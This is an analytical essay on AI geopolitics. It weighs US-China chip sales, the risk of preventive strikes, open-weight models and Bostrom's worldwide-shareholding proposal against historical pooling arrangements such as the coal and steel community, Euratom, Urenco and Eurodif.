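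A country that leads in AI can still have reason to sell its technology to the runner-up. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has described the objective as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models process.) On this reasoning, a Chinese company that uses American technology helps the United States by adding to its leverage.

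The two main arguments for an American lead therefore conflict over chip sales to China. By Grieco's reasoning, selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives a dangerous rival a relative gain, whereas by the switching-cost argument it keeps China dependent. The switching-cost argument is weaker for China than for most customers, because Beijing is spending heavily to replace American chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Beijing's support for the chip industry at more than $150 billion since 2014, plus a package worth up to $47.5 billion announced in 2024.

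China's leaders also want to be ahead. Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and the government's AI+ framework calls AI "a new focus of international competition". But Werbach thinks that Chinese developers are less preoccupied with AGI than American ones, and that China treats AI more as a means to other goals.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues see as part of an effort to shape the global AI order. The most concrete thing China already shares is finished models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and Alibaba and Baidu have moved in the same direction, probably with the state's encouragement. Foreign users can run and adapt these models, but they get no vote on what the companies build next.

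### Why a lead may be dangerous

Goldstein and Salib warn that a country falling behind might attack the leader. This follows from Waltz's own assumptions. If states care above all about survival, a large American lead gives China a reason to act before it is too late.

Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a probability p that the United States will use its lead to disarm them, which they count as a loss of 100. They expect a strike on American data centres to bring retaliation and other damage, which they count as a loss of 40. If the strike were certain to end the danger, they would prefer it to waiting if p were above 0.4. If it had only a 50% chance of success, p would have to be above 0.8. Spreading data centres among allies, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend, could therefore make a strike less tempting by lowering its chance of success, but a bigger lead would make it more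 tempting by raising p.

In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite these attacks as a reason not to rely too much on the Gulf, and expect data centres to become more tempting military targets as they grow more valuable. That would apply to data centres in Texas too, though attacking the United States would be far more dangerous.

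Even without an attack, the United States and China cannot each have a modest lead in power over the other. Each may want a lead only for its own protection, but the other will see it as a threat and try to overtake. A joint laboratory is meant to stop this cycle, which a successful coalition of democracies could speed up.

Dependence on one supplier can also turn friends into competitors. A customer who can't leave is easier to exploit, though Fedasiuk treats the difficulty of leaving as a source of peace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a supplier might restrict access to raise prices, to keep scarce computing power for itself or to enforce sanctions. A local data centre offers only partial protection, because a model that no longer receives updates soon falls behind. Washington's suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that even allies could lose access.

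Some countries are already looking for alternatives. France and the United Arab Emirates are planning a joint data centre worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to work together. Fedasiuk himself warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats its partners as vassals. An American-led coalition would therefore need to give its members some control over supply. The more control they had, the more the coalition would resemble shared ownership.

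### Evidence that could settle the dispute

How much the United States would lose by sharing a laboratory with China depends on how much China could learn without one. If Chinese spies can already copy the best American weights, sharing them gives away fairly little, and the United States is racing without gaining much of a lead. If American laboratories can keep their weights and methods secret, Grieco's objection is much stronger. Reliable records of thefts and regular measurements of the gap between the best American and Chinese models would help to settle this.

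What the leader does with its lead also matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a comfortable lead to let the leader be more cautious. One could test this by checking whether American developers spend longer on safety work when Chinese models are further behind, or whether domestic competition determines their pace regardless.

The danger of a preventive attack depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which is harder to observe. Military plans to attack data centres would be a bad sign. If Beijing instead responded to a growing American lead by buying more American services or concentrating on robots and factories, the lead would look much safer.

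## The view that open models and worldwide shareholding can do the work of a joint project

Rivals might be able to lower the stakes of the AI race without a joint laboratory. Developers could publish their model weights for anyone to download, or AI could stay with private companies while people and governments all over the world bought shares in them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about fully open development but tentatively favours worldwide shareholding.

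### What openness does to a lead

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) looks mainly at developers that promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. These are non-rival goods, so a developer that publishes them can still use them, but it loses the advantage of exclusive use. When developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them can build something close to the best system. No small group is then likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself.

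Bostrom thought this closer race would be more dangerous. Some safety work may be possible only once a powerful system exists, and a developer whose competitors are a month behind could not stop to do it, or adopt safety measures that make its system slower, without giving up first place. Having more competitors also raises the chance that at least one is reckless. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being reckless, that chance is 27% with three developers and 96% with thirty.

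Openness also changes who is likely to win. A single company might make a secret breakthrough that no government has, but computing power counts for more once methods are public, and Bostrom expected influence to then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. In 2017 he described computing power as fairly widely distributed between countries. The United States now has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so the same reasoning suggests that publishing every algorithm would leave it with a large advantage.

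Openness could still calm a race if it convinced competitors that they would share in the benefits even if they lost. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer who can stop publishing at any time has not made a credible promise to share. A careful developer would want to be able to stop if its next system turned out to be dangerous. Bostrom therefore preferred partial openness, in which developers share their safety techniques, goals and plans but not necessarily their most powerful methods.

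Publishing weights differs from the kind of openness Bostrom mainly had in mind. The recipient gets a finished model without paying to train it, but the developer can keep its training methods, data and next model to itself.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. It compared models on an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

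The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Because these scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations. Requiring a higher score outright would have given an average lag of six months.

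The true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Developers of closed models also sometimes keep their best ones unreleased.

Later estimates vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, partly because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. This fits Bostrom's prediction that computing power would separate developers who have similar methods.

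Another reason is that American developers are getting better at preventing distillation, in which one company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Many people believe Chinese companies have relied on distillation, though several of the companies deny it. This matters for Bostrom's worry about pauses. If an American developer paused for six months while open models were four months behind, those models could be two months ahead when it resumed. But if they had improved mainly by learning from the American model, the pause would slow them down too.

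The lag also shows how much the leaders still withhold. Companies that are behind have published most of the strongest open models, while the American leaders have kept their best weights closed. Open release has therefore helped other countries get closer to the frontier without any leader agreeing to share. It may already have made the American lead less valuable commercially. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do much of the programming work behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A lead of a few months could still be valuable in a cyberattack.

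### Who gets the credit for a free model

A country can gain prestige by releasing a model that anybody can download. The model probably has little symbolic value for the countries that download it, because having it doesn't set them apart.

*Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski's article for the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls China's strategy "soft power as a download". The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 briefly led a ranking of open models in April 2026, and researchers in Montreal have adapted Qwen, another Chinese model, to 20 African languages. Rohozinski thinks these models appeal to governments because a government can run a downloaded model under its own laws, whereas an American president can change the terms on which American companies serve foreigners.

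His article makes a strategic argument and doesn't measure whether users of Kimi or Qwen think better of China. There is more evidence of an effect on American opinion. DeepSeek's open model R1 caused a shock in January 2025, although Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people still feel that shock, even though evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but none of them could say how big.

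A free model can make a race worse by making the country that released it look stronger than it is. It can also start a contest over who gives away the best model. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* (PYMNTS) reports that two American companies have since released open models for businesses, and that two Chinese developers responded by cutting prices. This rivalry is good for customers and much less frightening than an arms race, but the governments involved still care who is ahead.

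A country can also gain some of the prestige by publishing its own model. Switzerland trained one called Apertus on its national supercomputer and released it in September 2025. Adapting a Chinese or American model may give a country a better system for less money, but it will earn the country less credit.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, watch how they use it or add a safeguard it forgot. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, a hospital in Paris could have kept using the model despite Washington's order in June 2026, but so could any hacker officials were worried about.

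Bostrom's most alarming example is a cheap engineered microbe that could devastate the natural environment and would be extremely expensive to defend against. The more groups that could make it, the more likely one of them would release it by accident, for blackmail or in a war. If an open model gave thousands of groups that ability, a balance of power between Washington and Beijing would offer little protection.

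Openness has safety benefits too. Outside researchers can study an open model directly, and Bostrom thought they might correct its builders' optimism. The lag also gives defenders some time. A bank could use a closed model to find and repair flaws in its software before criminals got an open model of equal ability. Four months may be enough for a bank, but the operator of a power grid with old equipment would probably need longer.

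Open release also leaves most computing power where it was, so a government with few chips still could not run many copies of a model. This shortage could get worse, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI models' output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grows three- to fourfold.

### Shares in the company that builds AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing the ownership of AI companies instead of their models. Private companies would continue to develop AI under government regulation, and investors worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the current system, in which anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. There could be one leading company or several.

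In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells shares to people and governments everywhere. Even China could buy them, though any one country might be limited to 20%. The United States could still block products it considered unsafe, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company would have a more active board than most, and he hopes charities would own a significant part of it.

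Some shareholders would have more influence than others. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that anyone could buy class A shares with one vote each, while some class C shares with 1,000 votes each would go to founders and other key parties. Suppose the company issued a million class A shares and 2,000 class C shares, all with equal rights to profits. The class C shareholders would get 0.2% of the profits and two-thirds of the votes. If China bought a fifth of the class A shares, it would get about 20% of the profits and less than 7% of the votes.

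Bostrom's main reason for selling shares widely is that it would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company. Multinationals that build expensive plants in countries with unreliable courts do something similar when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors. Foreign governments would also have a peaceful way to gain from an American success, which might make them less desperate to beat or sabotage the company.

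Bostrom also argues that worldwide shareholding would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and his comparison covers shares rather than votes. Special voting shares could make control much more concentrated than profits.

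### Compared with a government project

Bostrom compares his proposal with three kinds of government project.

| Model | Who would own it | Who would pay | Main drawback, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | It would exclude almost 96% of the world's people and give rivals more reason to race |
| CERN | Several governments | Their taxpayers | An international staff would make secrets hard to keep, and the project might be too slow |
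| Intelsat | Member countries, in proportion to investment and use | Mostly governments | It would need a treaty, and fewer private investors would have a reason to defend it |
| Open global investment | Private and public investors everywhere | The investors | Rivals would probably continue their own projects |

None of these would prevent competing projects without a separate ban. Bostrom accepts that China might be more willing to close its own programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American company. He also thinks some governments would find an official collaboration more dignified than buying shares in a foreign firm. Shares would therefore probably give a country less prestige than membership of a joint laboratory, even if they earned it more money.

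Bostrom finds worldwide shareholding most appealing if AGI is coming soon. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, but companies can sell shares under existing laws, and AI developers are more likely to accept new investors than nationalisation. If AI then improves very quickly, regulators won't have time to write a rule for every problem, so Bostrom suggests that officials could meet the company's managers regularly or even work inside the company. Either the company or the government could then stop a dangerous system, whereas in a government project only the government could.

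The speed advantage is greater for selling shares than for protecting them. Bostrom would ideally put the promise not to seize the company into laws and treaties, which would take time. Until then, foreign investors would have to rely mostly on ordinary property law and statements by American officials.

### When the host government steps in

Bostrom thinks property law protects foreign shareholders better than it might seem. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Agreements between governments are less secure. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation would continue afterwards, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology. Congress can also override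 a formal treaty with a later law, leaving the other country with no remedy in American courts.

However, compensation would not give shareholders control over the technology. Suppose a foreign pension fund owned 3% of an American AI company when the government took it over in a crisis. A court might eventually award the fund a fair price, but the fund would have had no say in how the government used the company's AI in the meantime. Money can also be a poor substitute for what was taken, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld their right to about $100 million in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

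The government might not need to take over the company. It already has the power to make companies fill its orders first, to limit the voting rights of foreign investors and to freeze foreign assets in an emergency. The order against Fable 5 cut off foreign users without changing who owned Anthropic.

Bostrom suggests that the company could keep model weights and data centres in several countries, so that no government could seize everything. Foreign governments could also hold electronic keys to the American data centres. If nine countries each sent a regular signal and the data centres needed at least four signals to keep running, shutting them down would take at least six countries withholding their signals. These measures would give foreign shareholders real power, but they would also require Washington to accept much of the foreign control that makes a joint laboratory hard to negotiate.

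China might keep its own AI programme even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them, because Washington could still refuse to sell it the best systems. Bostrom concedes that the profits and votes his model would offer rivals are currently "certainly not enough" to make them give up their own efforts. He thinks they might reconsider if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could end in catastrophe for everyone.

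Shareholding may also be hard to make mutual. One reader pointed out that China has weaker property rights and more political interference in companies. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. But if American investors can't trust their shares in Chinese companies, those shares do little to reassure the United States, and shareholding reduces only China's fear of losing the race.

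## Did pooling reduce the military worth of coal, steel and nuclear technology?

Pooling did little to reduce the military usefulness of coal, steel or nuclear technology. It may have made some governments less afraid of each other, but this is harder to establish. Judging a pool's effect requires knowing whether it covered military uses, whether a member could keep the capability if it left, and what else could explain why a rivalry faded or continued.

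The European Coal and Steel Community has the longest record, from 1952 to 2002. Its two main members, France and Germany, had fought each other in three wars between 1870 and 1945.

### What the High Authority could enforce

In February 1953 the six members opened their common market for coal and iron ore by agreeing to abolish tariffs and quotas, although none were in force at the time. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, therefore call the vote mainly symbolic and describe the Community over its fifty years as mainly a "paper tiger".

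In 1954 the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community admitted that most firms were breaking the Community's price rules by not charging the prices they had published. It then let them charge up to 2.5% above or below the published price, so a mill that advertised steel at 100 marks could charge anything from 97.50 to 102.50. French and Italian steelmakers took the High Authority to the Community's court, which ruled the margin illegal. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority, which was in charge of enforcing the rules, was the only body really held to them.

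Governments ignored the rules too. France went on controlling steel prices at home and gave its steelmakers cheap loans. West Germany delayed the break-up of the big Ruhr companies until everyone dropped the idea in 1958. Italy kept its special exemptions after they should have expired, and its steel output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to 12.7 million in 1965. When the Dutch coal association challenged a German subsidy for miners in 1956, the court took five years to rule against it and Germany took another three to repeal it.

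A secret discount is much easier to hide than a mill for armour plate, so this record doesn't prove that West Germany could have rearmed unnoticed. But it suggests that the High Authority was even weaker than the text of the treaty implies.

The treaty left weapons to national governments. Flandin (1951), a former French prime minister, complained in *Political aspects of the Schuman plan* that Schuman had promised to pool production but the treaty only created a single market. He also noted that West Germany had already been allowed to make more steel because of Western rearmament. So military demand was increasing the supply of German steel while French officials were negotiating a treaty to make it harmless. Flandin expected the Ruhr to dominate the markets of Europe and Africa after the five-year transition, but Alter and Steinberg judge that German industry was in no position to dominate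 even the European market in the 1950s.

West Germany founded a new army in 1955, and in 1965 West German factories were delivering Leopard tanks. The steel in them was as useful for war as any the Ruhr had made, but France did not treat the tanks as a threat, because they were meant for use against the Soviet bloc.

The coal and steel treaty contained no procedure for withdrawal, but a government could easily have repudiated it and kept its mines and mills, which stayed on national soil with their existing owners. It would also have kept everything it had built as a member.

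### The coal crisis of 1959

Monnet designed the Community for a Europe short of coal, but by the late 1950s Europe had too much. American coal had become cheap to ship, and factories and households were switching to oil and gas. Unsold stocks at the pits rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958.

In May 1959 the High Authority asked the Council of Ministers to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it impose production quotas and restrict imports. TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits* explains why governments were unwilling. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, disliked quotas and preferred a national tariff on American coal. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying American coal because it was cheaper. The French hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, since this would help Belgian miners by putting French miners out of work.

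The Council refused on 14 May. Accounts of the vote differ, even among those published by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* reports that all six governments opposed direct intervention. An account of the meeting published by CVCE (1997) reports that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour, though Luxembourg's minister had to be asked repeatedly for a firm answer. The second account is more likely to be right. CVCE's *The Special Council of Ministers (4-14 May 1959)* lists a *Le Monde* headline from two days after the vote that names only France, Germany and Italy as rejecting the plan, and Alter and Steinberg name the same three.

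The High Authority was limited to smaller measures, such as helping unemployed miners and allowing Belgium to subsidise its coal. It didn't get its emergency powers for steel until 1981, when compulsory quotas covered about 80% of steel products. By then governments had spent five expensive years failing to solve the problem themselves, and were happy for officials in Brussels to take the blame for closures. Alter and Steinberg add that governments were less afraid of the powers becoming permanent because the treaty was nearing its end.

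Nobody seems to have argued about security in 1959. The ministers quarrelled over jobs, tariffs and the price of fuel, and no government treated German coal as the raw material for a future invasion. If peace between France and Germany had depended on the High Authority's power, its public defeat should have worried the French, but France helped to defeat it.

The Community may already have achieved its purpose by then, or its rules may have been a safeguard that happened not to be needed. The rules for sharing out coal and steel in a serious shortage, which would have mattered most in a rush to rearm, were never really tested in these years because supply was never critically short.

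### Did the Community make the peace?

Historians broadly agree that the European Coal and Steel Community did little to change the economy. Gillingham (1991), in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955*, concludes that it restored the European economy instead of reforming it, and left heavy industry under the control of the Ruhr's giant companies. William Diebold, an earlier historian of the Community, found little evidence that it had altered production or trade.

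Gillingham has a low opinion of the European Coal and Steel Community's performance, but he credits the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked every large attempt to reorganise the Continent since 1918. *Revisiting John Gillingham, Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955* (Hoerber, 2017) reports that he calls the Community the "success of a failure". It produced few concrete results, but it led France to give up its policy of holding Germany down and become Germany's partner instead, and it set a precedent for later treaties.

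The British historian Alan Milward gave a less flattering account of the motives, claiming that "the Schuman Plan was invented to safeguard the Monnet Plan" (quoted in *L'Unité de l'Europe est à ce prix*, a chapter on the French steel industry). The Monnet Plan, Monnet's earlier programme for modernising French industry, needed German coal. In June 1947 France was getting more than 71% of its coal imports from the United States, and the chapter records that Monnet's planners thought this could not continue.

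In Milward's wider theory, governments shared some sovereignty because it helped them give their voters jobs and welfare. *The European Rescue of the Nation State*, the European Parliament's summary of his best-known book, gives Belgium as an example, because European help softened the closure of its mines. Milward thought containing Germany was a secondary aim that governments could have achieved by other means.

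Perry Anderson disputes this in the London Review of Books. He points out that France wanted to contain Germany well before anyone in Paris agreed that integration would be good for trade. Germany had nearly conquered the Continent, so the other governments had reason to contain it regardless of the economics. He also thinks a customs union would have served the economic purposes Milward describes, without a supranational commission or a court able to strike down national laws. He sees the Schuman Plan as a strategic bargain in which France got protection against German rearmament and West Germany escaped Allied control of its economy.

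*The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) suggests that the most important bargain was between Bonn and Washington. Monnet wanted to make the Ruhr's steel companies sell their coal mines, but he had to ask John J. McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, for help. The negotiated safeguards proved unenforceable and unnecessary, which may partly explain the Community's good start.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate signing the treaty from administering it. Signing it settled the future of the Ruhr on terms both countries could accept, and there is fairly good evidence that this mattered. The evidence that two decades of joint regulation then restrained Germany is poor, because the regulators were weak and Germany showed no sign of needing restraint.

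### American troops, the Soviet threat and oil

Several other things could have ended the rivalry between France and Germany, and some of them came before the pool. American troops had been in western Germany since 1945. The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 committed the United States to defending France and most of its neighbours, so a German attack on France would have counted as an attack on the United States as well. West Germany joined the treaty in 1955. Germany was also divided, and its western half had no army for the Community's first three years.

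The Soviet Union also gave the two countries a common enemy. A note in *L'Unité de l'Europe est à ce prix* on a 1951 report about steelworks in the Loire says that people now feared Soviet bombers might attack French mills, as they had feared British bombers during the war, and does not mention German ones. According to Hoerber, Gillingham himself concluded that European integration could succeed only in the shadow of the Cold War, once Paris and Berlin were no longer at the centre of world politics and the danger of nuclear war had made their old feuds seem minor.

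The move away from coal came too late to explain why France and West Germany began cooperating. European coal consumption fell between 1950 and 1970, and a country that runs on imported oil has little to gain from seizing the Ruhr. But the coal glut came only at the end of the 1950s, when the two countries had already been cooperating for years. France's own nuclear bomb, first tested in 1960, also came too late. American nuclear weapons were there from the beginning, so their effect should be considered together with that of American troops.

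The end of the Cold War removed some of these supports. Germany reunited in 1990, the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States cut its forces in Europe from around 300,000 to around 100,000. The coal and steel treaty expired in 2002. France and Germany remained friends throughout, which shows that neither the Soviet threat nor the pool was still necessary, but doesn't show which of them was necessary in 1952. NATO and the much larger European Union were still in place, and by then few French or German citizens could remember the war.

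Britain refused to join the pool and stayed outside the Community until 1973, yet its relations with West Germany were as peaceful as France's. Greece and Turkey offer better evidence for pooling. Both joined NATO in 1952 but had no coal and steel community, and they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. American protection probably helped to stop them fighting, but it did not end their rivalry. Something besides American protection seems to have helped end the rivalry between France and Germany, and the pool is one of several possible causes.

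### Two attempts to pool weapons

Governments have also considered pooling the weapons themselves. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe, which alarmed the French. The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army so that Germans could serve without Germany having an army of its own.

The same six governments signed a treaty for the European Defence Community in May 1952. Its soldiers would have worn a common uniform and been funded from a common budget, and members would have needed permission from a joint commissariat to make arms. To attack alone, a German government would first have had to pull its troops out of a mixed force. But France could have kept national forces for its colonies, so it would have given up less than West Germany.

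On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without fully debating its contents. Anderson attributes the defeat to Socialist votes. The same Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty less than three years earlier.

Later events suggest that shared ownership was not essential. West Germany joined NATO the next May with a national army, which Pleven's plan was meant to prevent. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Britain promised to keep troops on the Continent. France and West Germany stayed at peace under an arrangement based on limits, promises and a strong American ally, without joint ownership of arms.

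The Multilateral Force was an American proposal to give allies a part in nuclear defence. The version that the Kennedy administration promoted in 1963 would have had 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. Each ship's crew would have come from at least three countries, so no government could order its own sailors to bring a ship home. Firing would have required American consent. The United States and West Germany would have paid most of the cost.

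NATO's proposed Multilateral Force is the nearest anyone has come to designing a jointly owned weapon that a member could not steal. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew in 1964 and 1965, which suggests that the crew arrangement was workable. But the force could not have fired without Washington's agreement, so it would have given the allies little power they didn't already have through NATO. France wanted its own weapons and Britain was unenthusiastic, and at the end of 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing for the force.

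The Soviet Union had objected strongly because it saw the fleet as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons. The pool was meant to reassure allies, but it frightened the Soviet Union even though it would have added no independent German power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed that route by forbidding nuclear states to transfer their weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". West Germany got a seat on a NATO nuclear planning committee instead.

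### Euratom and the French bomb

Civil nuclear pools faced fewer obstacles, largely because they excluded weapons. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. Monnet had higher hopes for it than for the common market created on the same day, because he and others expected atomic power to solve Europe's energy problems.

Formally, Euratom went further than the coal and steel pool had. Under Article 86 of its treaty, the Community owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states. But that ownership covers only material subject to Euratom's inspections, and Article 84 exempts material that a member is processing for defence, so plutonium in a French bomb would belong to France.

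France made full use of the exemption. It was already producing plutonium at Marcoule when it signed the treaty, and it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 without having to break any rule or leave Euratom.

The defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy held secret talks in 1957 and 1958 about developing nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after he returned to power. He was willing to share reactors and research, but wanted the bomb for France alone.

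Euratom could still have reduced the danger from West Germany, because its inspectors could check West German nuclear materials. But West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons, and it depended on the United States for protection. Inspections only made that promise easier to believe.

### How Urenco's designs reached Pakistan

Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up by treaty in 1970, shares technology as well as products. It enriches uranium for reactors by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same machines can make bomb material if the gas goes through them enough times. The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and international inspectors check the plants.

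None of the three partners has used Urenco to build a bomb. Britain already had nuclear weapons and its own source of material for them. West Germany and the Netherlands had the skills to enrich uranium for a weapon, and could have kept those skills and a plant if they had left Urenco. They had little reason to, since both were in NATO and had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Urenco's partners failed to keep their centrifuge technology from a country outside the partnership. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 for an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers, and ran the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear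 weapons in 1998.

National programmes leak too, as when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American bomb to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. But pooling gave Khan an opportunity he would not otherwise have had, because Dutch engineers needed the German documents in Dutch only once the two countries were working together. Every additional partner meant more contractors, more copies of documents and more people with a reason to read them.

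Urenco later became more cautious. When it built a plant in the United States, it supplied the centrifuges as a "black box", so that the host country could have the enriched uranium without learning how to make the machines. Its joint venture with France uses the same arrangement. Members can therefore share the output widely while restricting the know-how, but this could not recover the designs that Khan had already taken.

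A. Q. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran was also a shareholder in Eurodif, a European enrichment company.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif, founded in 1973, gave its shareholders fuel but no technology. Sweden soon dropped out, and in 1975 the Shah's government took over Sweden's share through Sofidif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran had an indirect stake of 10%. Iran also lent France $1 billion towards Eurodif's enrichment plant and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium.

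Iran never received any uranium. After the 1979 revolution, its new government cancelled the Shah's nuclear programme and wanted its loan back. It later changed its mind and asked for uranium, but France refused, saying the contract had lapsed. The two governments argued until 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares but still had no right to fuel.

The design worked well as a barrier against the spread of weapons. Iran learned nothing about enrichment from owning part of Eurodif, and it could not take the plant with it if it left, because the plant was in southern France. France made its own weapons outside the pool, as it did under Euratom, and enriched uranium for them at a separate military plant on the neighbouring Pierrelatte site.

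The design gave Iran little reason to go without a national programme. Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that they can't rely on foreign suppliers. In 1987 Iran bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network and began building the capability that its shares were supposed to make unnecessary. Eurodif alone does not explain this, since Iran was also at war with Iraq, which had its own nuclear programme. But a government deciding whether to rely on a share in another country's plant would learn from Iran's experience that the host can withhold the product when relations turn bad.

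### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank is a response to that fear. It stores 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor, at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett, contributed $150 million, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

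A country can buy low-enriched uranium from the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank at market prices if its normal supply fails for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial and it has accepted the agency's inspections. Because the agency owns the stock, no single supplier can refuse a sale over an unrelated dispute. Buyers keep the right to enrich uranium because developing countries objected to losing it. In 2005, the agency's expert group had expected that buyers would have to give up enrichment.

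There is no public record of any country having drawn on the nuclear fuel bank. That could mean the bank deters suppliers from threatening a cut-off, since their customers can go elsewhere. It could equally mean that the ordinary market is reliable enough for the customers who qualify. Iran had its own centrifuges long before the bank opened, and one reactor's worth of fuel was unlikely to make it give them up. The bank could only remove one argument for building an enrichment plant, because it contains no weapons and no technology for making them.

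### Separating the effect of pooling from the choice to pool

| Pool | Was military use inside it? | Could a member leave with the capability? | What else could explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | No | Yes, with its own mines and mills | American protection, the Soviet threat, a divided Germany |
| European Defence Community (never began) | Yes, except for some national forces | Only by pulling its troops out of a mixed army | NATO and German promises took its place |
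| Multilateral Force (never began) | Yes, under an American veto | Hardly, because of the mixed crews | NATO already provided nuclear protection |
| Euratom | No | Yes, and France did not need to leave | American protection and West Germany's earlier promise |
| Urenco | No | Yes, and an outsider took the designs | NATO and the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Eurodif | No | Only France, which had the plant | Revolution and war in Iran |
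| Fuel bank | No | No, it supplies only fuel | A reliable market for uranium |

The two pools that would have included weapons were never created. The five that were created left weapons out, so they could have reduced military power only indirectly. Governments agree most easily to share what they can share without much loss, which probably explains this pattern. The five pools are therefore poor evidence about the pools that would matter most.

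Almost all the members were also American allies when they joined, so they were not a random selection of rivals. Suppose ten pairs of former enemies come under American protection and five of those pairs each set up a pool. None of the ten pairs goes to war, while four out of ten unprotected pairs do. Someone who compared the five pairs with pools to the unprotected pairs would conclude that pooling prevents war, even though the protected pairs without a pool also stayed at peace.

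Iran is the only member that stopped being an American ally after joining, and its share became worthless to it within a few years. A single case involving a revolution can't establish a rule, but it suggests that the pool depended on friendly relations at least as much as it supported them.

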